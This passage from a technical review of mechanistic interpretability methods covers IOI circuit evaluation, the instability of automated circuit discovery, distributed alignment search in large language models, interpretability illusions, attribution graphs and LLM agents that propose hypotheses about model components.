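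Restoring the missing connections from the repeated "Mary" (10 for two mentions, 20 for three) brought the circuit's logit difference down to 77% and 79% of the model's. Repeating the original path-patching search on the new sentences turned up the same 26 heads. So the heads and most of their described roles held up well, but "remove all repeated names" doesn't correctly describe what they jointly compute. The model seems to weigh the repeated names against each other, and it does better when "Mary" comes first. Previous token head 2.2 may contribute to this, because it attends mostly to whichever name appeared first.

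Stating the algorithm was useful here because the researchers could use it to choose which sentences to test. A statement in words was enough for sentences with two mentions of "Mary". For three mentions, Nainani and colleagues read the algorithm as suppressing the most frequent name, which would make the model answer "John", but the original wording would give no answer. An explicit causal model would have fixed one prediction before the experiment.

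Interchange interventions would also have avoided the misleading score, because they leave the rest of the network running and do not cut off the second "Mary". Ordinary activation patching in the full model would too, so this benefit isn't specific to causal abstraction.

More recent work examines the same mismatch between circuits and models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits account for a model's errors as well as its correct answers. For IOI, it keeps the published heads and searches for components to add. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies how models compensate for damage, also begins its experiments with the roles of the IOI heads taken as settled.

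### What happens when analysts make different choices

Researchers now often find circuits with software, which adds choices to the ones that Miller and colleagues studied. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices affect the result for IOI in GPT-2 small. He varied seven things:

- the method that scores connections
- the type of ablation
- the corrupted sentences
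- the performance measure
- the threshold that determines circuit size
- the sentence template
- the random sample of sentences

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered his analysis plan before running the main experiment.

Mahale asked whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. To find out, he wrote code that turns each circuit into a simple statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few or many components. Two analysts who make different but reasonable choices should at least agree on this statement.

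Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that many components take part, mainly in early layers (41%), followed by the statement that few components take part, mainly in late layers (28%). A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

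The 73.2% rate overstates the disagreement about where the behaviour happens, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and larger ones involve more components. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% to 42% for random circuits. But the 27% average includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections, all of which led to the same statement. At each smaller size, the rate was between 34% and 58%, so analysts who agreed on the size of a small circuit would still often disagree about which layers matter.

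Some disagreement between circuits could be harmless if they were interchangeable parts of one mechanism. Mahale argues that they are not, because pairs of circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than their overall accuracy would predict. However, the least accurate group of circuits was right only 51% of the time, about as often as a guess between two names. Almost every circuit passed one of the performance measures, and circuits selected with that measure made up 52% of the final sample. Requiring circuits to perform the task would probably have removed many of the weakest ones and might have reduced the disagreement. Mahale tested only one model on one task, and had registered but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

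Mahale's study weakens claims that rest on a single run of a discovery tool. It has less bearing on the original IOI account, which also relied on experiments with individual heads. Mahale's statements contain no variables or rules, so they can't show whether two circuits run the same algorithm. A high-level model would give analysts something more useful to compare, but Mahale found the instability without one.

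In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that the method of comparison can also create agreement between circuits. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

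The two models seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them made the list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low from the start and sometimes close to chance. Researchers could therefore report either that the models share a circuit or that they don't, for the same models and task.

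Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu identified components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several logical rules but not in those for proofs using a single rule. Ablating these components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule proofs. This ordinary ablation, with a well-chosen control task, is good evidence that the components help combine rules. Sheng and Fu knew the proof rules exactly but did not map them onto variables inside the network.

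Circuits also differ between models that perform IOI equally well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the most important group of heads was the name movers in GPT-2 small, the previous token heads in Pythia 1B and the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B. Circuits can differ even between models with the same architecture. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the smallest set of heads that scored 0.9 had three members in GPT-2 small but two in each of five models that other researchers trained with the same architecture and different random seeds.

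These comparisons concern which heads matter and leave open whether the algorithm differs. Two networks could both detect a repeated name but have backup heads at different steps, so that ablation would make different steps look important. A high-level model could represent what the networks have in common while allowing a different alignment for each, but neither study tested this.

### Confidence intervals for intervention scores

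*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a more basic statistical problem, which is that researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and may stop once it looks good. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if they chose the number of tests in advance. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often researchers check the result and whenever they stop.

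Asiaee applied the method to both kinds of claim. The first kind, as in causal abstraction, is that a simpler model behaves like the original under matching interventions. Asiaee took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and made simplified versions of it by removing or merging neurons in one layer. He then swapped neuron values between images in the original and simplified networks and checked whether they gave the same answer.

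The best simplified network, which kept 256 of the layer's 512 neurons, agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%, so the score depends on the set of interventions tested. The result relies on causal abstraction, since the score compares two models under matching swaps, but it doesn't require an interpretable hypothesis, because the simplified network's variables have no stated meaning.

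The second kind of claim is that certain components support a behaviour. For IOI, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted sentences and restored selected heads to their values on the normal ones. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 96% and 97% of the logit difference. Asiaee needed about 110 tests to establish with 95% confidence that the three-head circuit recovered at least 90%. An older, more cautious method could not establish this with 2,000 tests. Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as 100%, so these scores would not show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

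The three heads are name movers. On a normal sentence, they have already selected "Mary" and are copying it to the output, so restoring them more or less inserts the answer. They would pass the recovery test even if the earlier heads did something different from what Wang and colleagues describe. Asiaee acknowledges that his method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't show that the score measures the right thing or that an abstraction captures the real causal structure. To test the earlier steps, a researcher has to change what the S-inhibition heads carry, such as the position of the repeated name, and compare the output with a prediction. Wang and colleagues did this in their experiment on the two signals, which is more informative about the algorithm than a precise recovery score for the name movers.

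## Testing high-level variables in large language models

Wang and colleagues could test the position signal in IOI because they had already traced it to four attention heads. Researchers studying larger models often start without that knowledge. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the residual stream typically has about 4,000 dimensions at each token position, and a variable could lie along any combination of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the variable's directions, and researchers have used it to test high-level models on networks far larger than GPT-2 small.

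### How distributed alignment search works

Suppose a user asks a language model to say "yes" only if an item costs between 2.00 and 6.00 dollars. One hypothesis is that the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound, stores the result, and later combines it with the upper bound. A researcher would test this with DAS as follows:

1. Choose the variable, which here is true if the price is above 2.00 and false otherwise.
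2. Build pairs of base and source prompts, and use the high-level model to predict the answer after each swap. With a base price of 3.50 and a source price of 1.00, the variable changes from true to false, so the answer should change from "yes" to "no". With a base of 8.00 and a source of 3.00, the variable is true in both, so the answer should stay "no".
3. Choose a site in the network, meaning a layer and a token position, and a number k of dimensions for the variable.
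4. Start with a random rotation as the alignment map, and swap the first k rotated coordinates from the source into the base.
5. Compare the output with the prediction and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, freeze the rotation and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

If R is the rotation matrix, the activation after the swap is

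h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

The mask m is 1 for the first k coordinates and 0 for the others, ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The pair with prices of 8.00 and 3.00 is especially useful because the source's own answer is "yes", so a subspace that carried only the final answer would give the wrong result.

The original method requires a separate training run for every k the researcher wants to try. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids these separate runs by learning k along with the rotation. For a single variable, coordinate i gets a weight of roughly sigmoid((b − i)/β), where b is a learned boundary. Early in training, β is large and the weights fall gradually from 1 to 0, so gradient descent can move the boundary. Training then shrinks β until nearly every weight is 0 or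 1, and the researcher rounds them before measuring IIA. The researcher still has to choose the high-level model and the sites.

### Price tagging in Alpaca-7B

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The task was the price question above, with random prices and bounds below 10 dollars. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models that solve the task perfectly and searched for these models' variables in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

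| High-level model | What it stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the price range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The price range itself | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

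The two boundary models clearly did best. They are compatible, since a network that stores both checks also stores the left one. The highest scores were picked from many sites and the best of three training runs, so luck may have raised them a little.

Tests on new prompts are better evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where its IIA was 0.94. They then used it unchanged on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, where its IIA was 0.95. The alignment for both boundaries still had an IIA of 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

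A LLaMA model with random weights did not pass these tests. On the training task, Boundless DAS found subspaces with an IIA of up to 0.69, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.66. The search could also make the random network favour the words "dog" and "give". IIA fell to zero in every test of generalization.

On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the highest IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. But the score should be compared with chance, not with Alpaca's accuracy of zero on these questions, because there are only two possible answers. Even if a swap has no effect, Alpaca's wrong answer to the base question will match the high-level model's prediction whenever that model predicts a change.

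The evidence against the two losing models is also narrower than it looks in the table. The price range comes before the price in the prompt, but the search covered only positions from the first digit of the price onward, plus one earlier token as a control. Alpaca could store the range at earlier positions and read it from there when it processes the price. Replacing the range's tokens in the input would amount to asking about a different range, which is the swap that the bracket-identity model describes. The low scores show that Alpaca probably doesn't carry the range forward in a form that a linear swap at a single later position can change.

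### Belief tracking in models with up to 405 billion parameters

Alpaca is small by current standards. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed causal model of how language models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. They tested it on Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, the last of which has almost 60 times as many parameters as Alpaca.

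In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the causal model, the network gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second. It then finds the answer in two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

- **Binding lookback.** The network uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the ID of the matching drink, which is "second".
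- **Answer lookback.** The network uses that ID to find the drink itself, "coffee".

If the story specifies that one character can see the other, the causal model adds a visibility lookback, which retrieves what the observed character did and updates the observer's beliefs.

To test the answer lookback, the researchers use a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copy the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. If the activation holds the answer, the output should become "tea". If it holds the ordering ID "first", the output should become "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story. If it holds neither, the output should stay "coffee".

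In Llama-3-70B, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. After layer 56, all 80 swaps produced "tea". The network therefore seems to represent the position of the answer first and the answer itself a few layers later. The "beer" result is stronger evidence than a high IIA on a yes-or-no task, because an intervention that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce "beer" so reliably.

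Prakash and colleagues got the same results whether they swapped the whole residual stream vector or only part of it. They selected the part with a learned mask over directions rather than DAS. The whole-vector swap is ordinary activation patching with no learned map, so no map could have done the computation in the network's place. The causal model was still important because it predicted "beer", which a description such as "the last token collects the answer" would not have predicted.

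The evidence covers a narrow set of cases. Each experiment used 80 stories with the same structure, and the model had answered questions about all of them correctly. Even 80 successes out of 80 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 4% on such stories. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in stories from another dataset, BigToM, so it is less likely to depend on their templates.

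Other tasks don't separate the hypotheses as clearly. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models choose a pronoun when a text mentions two people. In their example, a technician uses "they" and a customer mentioned later uses "she". A model should refer to the technician as "they" if it binds each pronoun to its person, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows stereotypes.

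Trinley and colleagues trained searches for three mechanisms (binding, recency and stereotype) in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Every mechanism reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.60 in some layer of every model, and two reached 1.00 in Gemma-2-9B. Two mechanisms can both score high because they often predict the same pronoun, the researchers warn, so the team built a separate dataset meant to isolate each mechanism. But in Qwen2.5-7B, binding scored 0.93 on the dataset meant to isolate it, below recency at 0.95 and stereotype at 1.00.

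They then froze each rotation and tested it on the other datasets. Recency behaved differently from the other two, but binding and stereotype seemed to occupy overlapping subspaces. This supports the claim that recency is a separate mechanism. There is less support for the claim that binding and stereotype are distinct, even though a search for either one succeeds.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

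Researchers usually choose their own tasks and high-level models, so their scores are hard to compare. In one track of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fixed the high-level models and the counterfactual pairs in advance and compared ways of locating the variables. They removed every example the network answered wrongly.

The table compares DAS with four other approaches. Three learn a mask that selects coordinates, one from the network's standard dimensions, one from its principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and one from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth swaps the whole activation vector. Each entry gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

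| Variable and model | DAS | Standard dimensions | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
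| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Carry in two-digit addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| Carry in two-digit addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that used the high-level model to learn the directions themselves. The answer letter is an easy target because the activation near the end of the network already contains it, so swapping the whole vector there scores 100%. The position of the right option is a better test because the predicted answer can differ from the answers to both original questions.

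Sparse autoencoder features did no better than standard dimensions overall, and often did worse. This counts against treating them as the natural units in which to look for a known variable. Other researchers had trained these publicly available autoencoders for no particular task, so specialized ones might do better. Every variable in the benchmark was specified beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether such features help researchers notice variables that nobody has thought of.

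For IOI, Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and name signals inside the four S-inhibition heads. The best assignment of whole heads put position in 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name in 8.10. DAS separated the signals modestly better by using parts of heads, reducing the mean squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.26 to 1.93 for position and from 2.67 to 2.19 for the name. An error of 1.93 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.4 logits. The average logit difference in Wang and colleagues' original data was 3.56, so the high-level model still predicts the logit difference for individual sentences only roughly.

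*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the causal-variable track. The team added non-linear steps to DAS, which raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%. The change did not improve the score for the carry variable, which was 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues want more controls before they accept that the gains reflect variables the network really uses.

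### The search for a carry variable

The carry is an obvious variable to look for when a model adds numbers. To compute 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. In MIB's test, replacing this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Half of MIB's pairs always require a change in the answer, and the other half require one about half the time, so features with no influence on the output would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma-2's results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. The difference may be because Llama treats a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma splits it into digits. The preprint also mistakenly defines the carry as 1 only when the digits add up to more than 10, which leaves out sums of exactly 10. If the code had the same mistake, about 9% of digit pairs would have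 the wrong label, too few to explain Gemma's scores.

A more detailed attempt also failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training. It looked for the carry in the models as they worked through four-digit additions step by step. In each pair of problems, the carry into one column differed, and swapping that carry between the two should have changed exactly one digit of the answer.

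Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, at four layers and two positions, and used another 256 pairs to choose the best intervention. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the first version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the second. These percentages look much worse than MIB's partly because the scales differ. In Dalton's test, every pair required a specific change, so a swap with no effect scored zero.

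The learned subspaces were also suspiciously large, taking up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, while the successful ones in Alpaca took up only 5% to 10%. In the first version of Olmo, the swap altered digits that should have stayed the same in 37.5% of cases.

Yet the models contain some information about carries. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% and 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing activations along the probes' directions had no measurable effect on the answer. In another test, on 64 pairs, replacing the activations of eight whole tokens never produced the complete predicted answer.

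These failures count against the claim that a single linear subspace, at one of the sites Dalton tried, controls the carry as the textbook algorithm requires. They don't show that the models never compute carries. Dalton lists other explanations: the computation may be spread over many places, the encoding may be non-linear, the sites may have been wrong, the training may have got stuck, or the carry may be the wrong abstraction.

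The written working may also have interfered. A swap changes an activation at one position but leaves the digits already written, which the model can read again. In a separate experiment, Dalton gave the models written solutions with wrong final answers to ten problems they could solve alone. The first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the second seven times. The text clearly influenced the result, so a model might still get the carry from the text after a swap has changed the carry internally.

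A claim that a network implements an algorithm is harder to refute than a claim about a specific alignment. If a paper publishes its rotation matrix, other researchers can test that alignment directly, and a low score on suitable pairs refutes the claim. But no number of failed searches can refute the claim that a network computes a carry somewhere, under some alignment. Wu and colleagues made the same point about Boundless DAS in 2023, adding that researchers can only test the high-level models they think of. A failed search would be stronger evidence that a variable is absent if the same procedure, with the same amount of data, had found another variable known to be present.

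### The dispute over dormant directions

A successful search can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap can have the predicted effect through a normally inactive pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion.

In a simple example, a network has three hidden neurons. For an input x, they hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

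Suppose a researcher swaps activations along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Before the swap, the base activations are 1, 0 and 1. Because the first neuron differs between the inputs, the swap raises both the first and the second neuron by 2. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output. The same happens for any pair of inputs, so the direction gets a perfect score although the network normally uses neither neuron to compute its output. Swapping the third neuron scores equally well, so optimizing the score by gradient descent need not lead to the third neuron.

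New test inputs would not expose the mistake, because the trick works on all of them. A better check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

Makelov and his co-authors found such cases in language models, on IOI and on factual recall. The hidden neurons of an MLP are a likely place for them. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons in each layer but compresses their output into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and his co-authors also presented a case on IOI where subspace patching succeeded. They knew where to look from earlier manual work on the circuit, so the informal account provided evidence that the score alone could not.

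In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and several colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it covers even intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it would reject some explanations that Makelov and his co-authors accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way the directions had been trained and evaluated.

The reply is a good reason not to treat every disconnected component as proof of a mistake. The problem remains in the three-neuron network, though, where the swap controls the output but gives the wrong account of how the network normally produces it. Such a swap may be good enough for steering a model, but it doesn't support a claim about mechanism. IIA cannot distinguish a swap that only controls the output from one that also reflects the network's normal mechanism. The whole-vector swaps in the belief-tracking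 study avoid this problem because they don't require choosing a direction, which could mix disconnected and dormant parts.

### Computing costs and human labour

Causal scrubbing can treat every path through a network separately, and even GPT-2 small has about 10^17 paths before counting token positions. In each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which makes 26 options.

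Researchers don't have to run all of these, because a hypothesis groups paths together and the algorithm samples inputs at random. But the computation needed grows quickly as the hypothesis becomes more detailed. If every component has three important inputs and the hypothesis goes back four steps, a single run needs 81 different inputs at the last step alone. Researchers can save computing time by leaving parts of the network unexplained, but then they learn less about those parts from the test.

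DAS avoids this growth in the number of paths, but it needs a training run for each variable at each site. The network's weights stay fixed, but every training step runs the network forward and sends gradients back to the site. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) kept each run small by learning a single direction in 100 steps, with four examples per step. They did a run at every layer and every position in their sentence templates, so three positions in a 16-layer model require 48 runs for one grammatical construction in one language.

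Boundless DAS takes more compute because it learns a full rotation matrix. In Alpaca, this matrix has 16.8 million entries, and the number of entries grows with the square of the activation's width. For models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, Trinley and colleagues considered a full search over layers computationally infeasible. Instead, they swapped whole vectors on 200 examples, which needs no training. Better hardware and more efficient code would ease these limits.

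Making counterfactual data mostly took human labour. Prakash and colleagues had to build a new dataset because existing tests of reasoning about beliefs had no suitable pairs of stories. Dalton's pairs had to differ in one carry while leaving the next carry and all but one digit of the answer unchanged. Boguraev and colleagues wrote matching sentence templates for 15 languages, but not every construction works in every language. Chinese has no grammatical number, for example, and the verb position in German and Dutch prevented a full match with the other languages.

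It is easy to produce more examples from a template once it has been designed. Trinley and colleagues had 14,400 for each of their diagnostic datasets. DAS doesn't always need that many. MIB's multiple-choice task had only about 110 training examples, and DAS still located the position of the right answer with an IIA of 93% to 96% in the best layer of each model. The difficult part is deciding which features of the prompts should vary and which should stay the same.

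Each new behaviour also needs its own high-level model, and a person has to write that too. Attribution graphs, which trace influences through a network on a single prompt, reduce this effort because they don't require a hypothesis in advance. Even a successful causal abstraction study covers very little of what a model does. Wu and colleagues restricted the width of the price range to between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. Their result describes how Alpaca compares one price with two bounds under a few closely related instructions. Finding out how it compares dates would require a new hypothesis, new pairs and new searches.

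## Where the high-level hypothesis comes from

Wu and colleagues could write four high-level models for Alpaca because people know several ways to check whether a price lies between two bounds. For other tasks, researchers have no high-level model to test because nobody knows which steps the network should take. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to solve protein folding.

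Informal work can start without a complete high-level model. Wang and colleagues found out which attention heads mattered before they worked out what each one did. With interchange interventions, researchers must specify the high-level model's variables, their values and the rules before the first measurement, because only that model determines what the output should be after a swap.

Familiar tasks have the opposite problem, which is too many candidate algorithms. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. In practice, researchers test the few they think of, which tend to be the ones people use to do the task.

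### How a wrong variable can score 78%

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples* what can happen when the chosen variable is wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to 99.7% accuracy on a logic task with the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They then tested a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a subspace at one position in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%.

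Later searches showed that this place held C, not the answer, which is enough to explain the high score. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. After a swap, the network combines "A and B" from the base with C from the source, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. If C is true in the source, both give True. If C is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens 62.5% of the time. A place that holds C should therefore score about 81%, compared with 53% for a place that has no influence on the output.

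A researcher who saw only the 78% could easily conclude that the hypothesis was mostly right and the network was a little noisy. Pîslar and colleagues raise the same worry about a score of 70%, which could come from a mostly correct analysis or a completely misleading one.

Choosing the hypothesis with the highest score doesn't solve this. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and tested several hypotheses about what each layer stores. In the first four layers, they could locate each number separately. Between layers 5 and 11, hypotheses such as "the network has added X and Y but not yet Z" had intermediate scores. A hypothesis with a single variable for the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, including the early ones where no addition had happened. If a swap transfers enough of the source's activations, the network will give the source's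 answer whether or not it has computed the sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it is always accurate but explains nothing about how the network adds.

### Searching for connections

Researchers can automate part of the search for a circuit without a high-level model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that does the repeated patching Wang and colleagues did by hand.

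ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and uses KL divergence to measure how far the predictions move from the full model's. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the resulting circuit included all five types of component they had described.

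This saves a lot of work, but the researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the corrupted prompts, how finely to divide the network, and τ. In one experiment, even the order in which ACDC tried the connections affected the result. The output is a list of connections, with no account of what they do. ACDC can return head 9.9 as part of the IOI circuit, but Conmy and colleagues leave it to the researcher to work out that this head copies a name.

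DAS has the complementary limitation that it only searches the network for a variable someone has already specified. A researcher could use ACDC to decide where to run DAS, which would reduce the computation needed, but would still have to propose the variable.

### Tracing features in a production model

Attribution graphs come closer to supplying variables, because their nodes have readable labels. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains the method. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, few of which are active at once.

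The researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it is active. For a given prompt, they compute how strongly the active features influence one another and the output, remove the weak influences, and group related features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections between Dallas and "Austin", so a weaker account, in which the model has memorized that link, is partly true as well. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

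This is close to an interchange intervention on a high-level model with a variable for the state and a rule that gives its capital. The main differences are that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and reported individual examples instead of a score over a stated set of pairs. Some new features had to be activated more strongly, particularly when they did not represent a US state. An interchange intervention has no such setting, because it uses the value from the source run unchanged.

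The graphs have also led researchers to revise their hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write rhyming couplets by improvising, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. For a couplet ending in "grab it" and "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended, and a similar intervention had an effect only when applied at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. Someone testing the improvisation hypothesis with DAS might have searched only near the end of the line.

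The obvious hypothesis may also have been wrong for arithmetic. Haiku uses separate circuits for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size, which shows that a language model can add without following the school method step by step. This doesn't explain why the searches for a carry variable failed, because they involved other models.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model also leaves out important parts of the computation:

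- It takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. A graph can therefore show what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the IOI circuit, this would omit the main step, in which the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Error nodes make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the original's. They keep the totals correct, but nobody can interpret them.

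The perturbation experiments were therefore necessary to connect the graphs to the real model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they couldn't relabel a feature to fit the result. Some of the agreement was automatic, because their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence because the technique does not guarantee them.

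They also argue that thinking of a hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it. Experienced users could often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting validation. They believe they would not have guessed many of these mechanisms, though they admit that they didn't preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. If they are right, causal abstraction formalizes the easier part of the work, although the 78% score for a wrong variable is a reason to doubt that testing is easy.

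### Language models that propose hypotheses

Khan and colleagues tried to automate the human part of the explanation. Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), uses a language model to study one component at a time. It runs code to inspect the component's activations, writes a hypothesis in words, designs an intervention to test it, and judges the result. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can propose another, up to three in total.

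HyVE was tested on 84 small transformers whose builders had trained them to match known programs under interchange interventions. Causal abstraction helped here by making it possible to check the agents' answers against those programs.

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right type of role for a component, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
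| Score for describing what the component does | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Described the whole task correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Same, without the testing stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common role would score 44%. The descriptions are more relevant to a causal model, and even the best agents earned only about 60% of the available credit for them. The circuits were also simple, averaging about two components each.

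The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came at later steps. In one example, a model proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the experiment it planned didn't test whether the component combines that information. In other cases the code crashed. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones will probably write fewer broken experiments, though code that runs correctly can still test the wrong claim.

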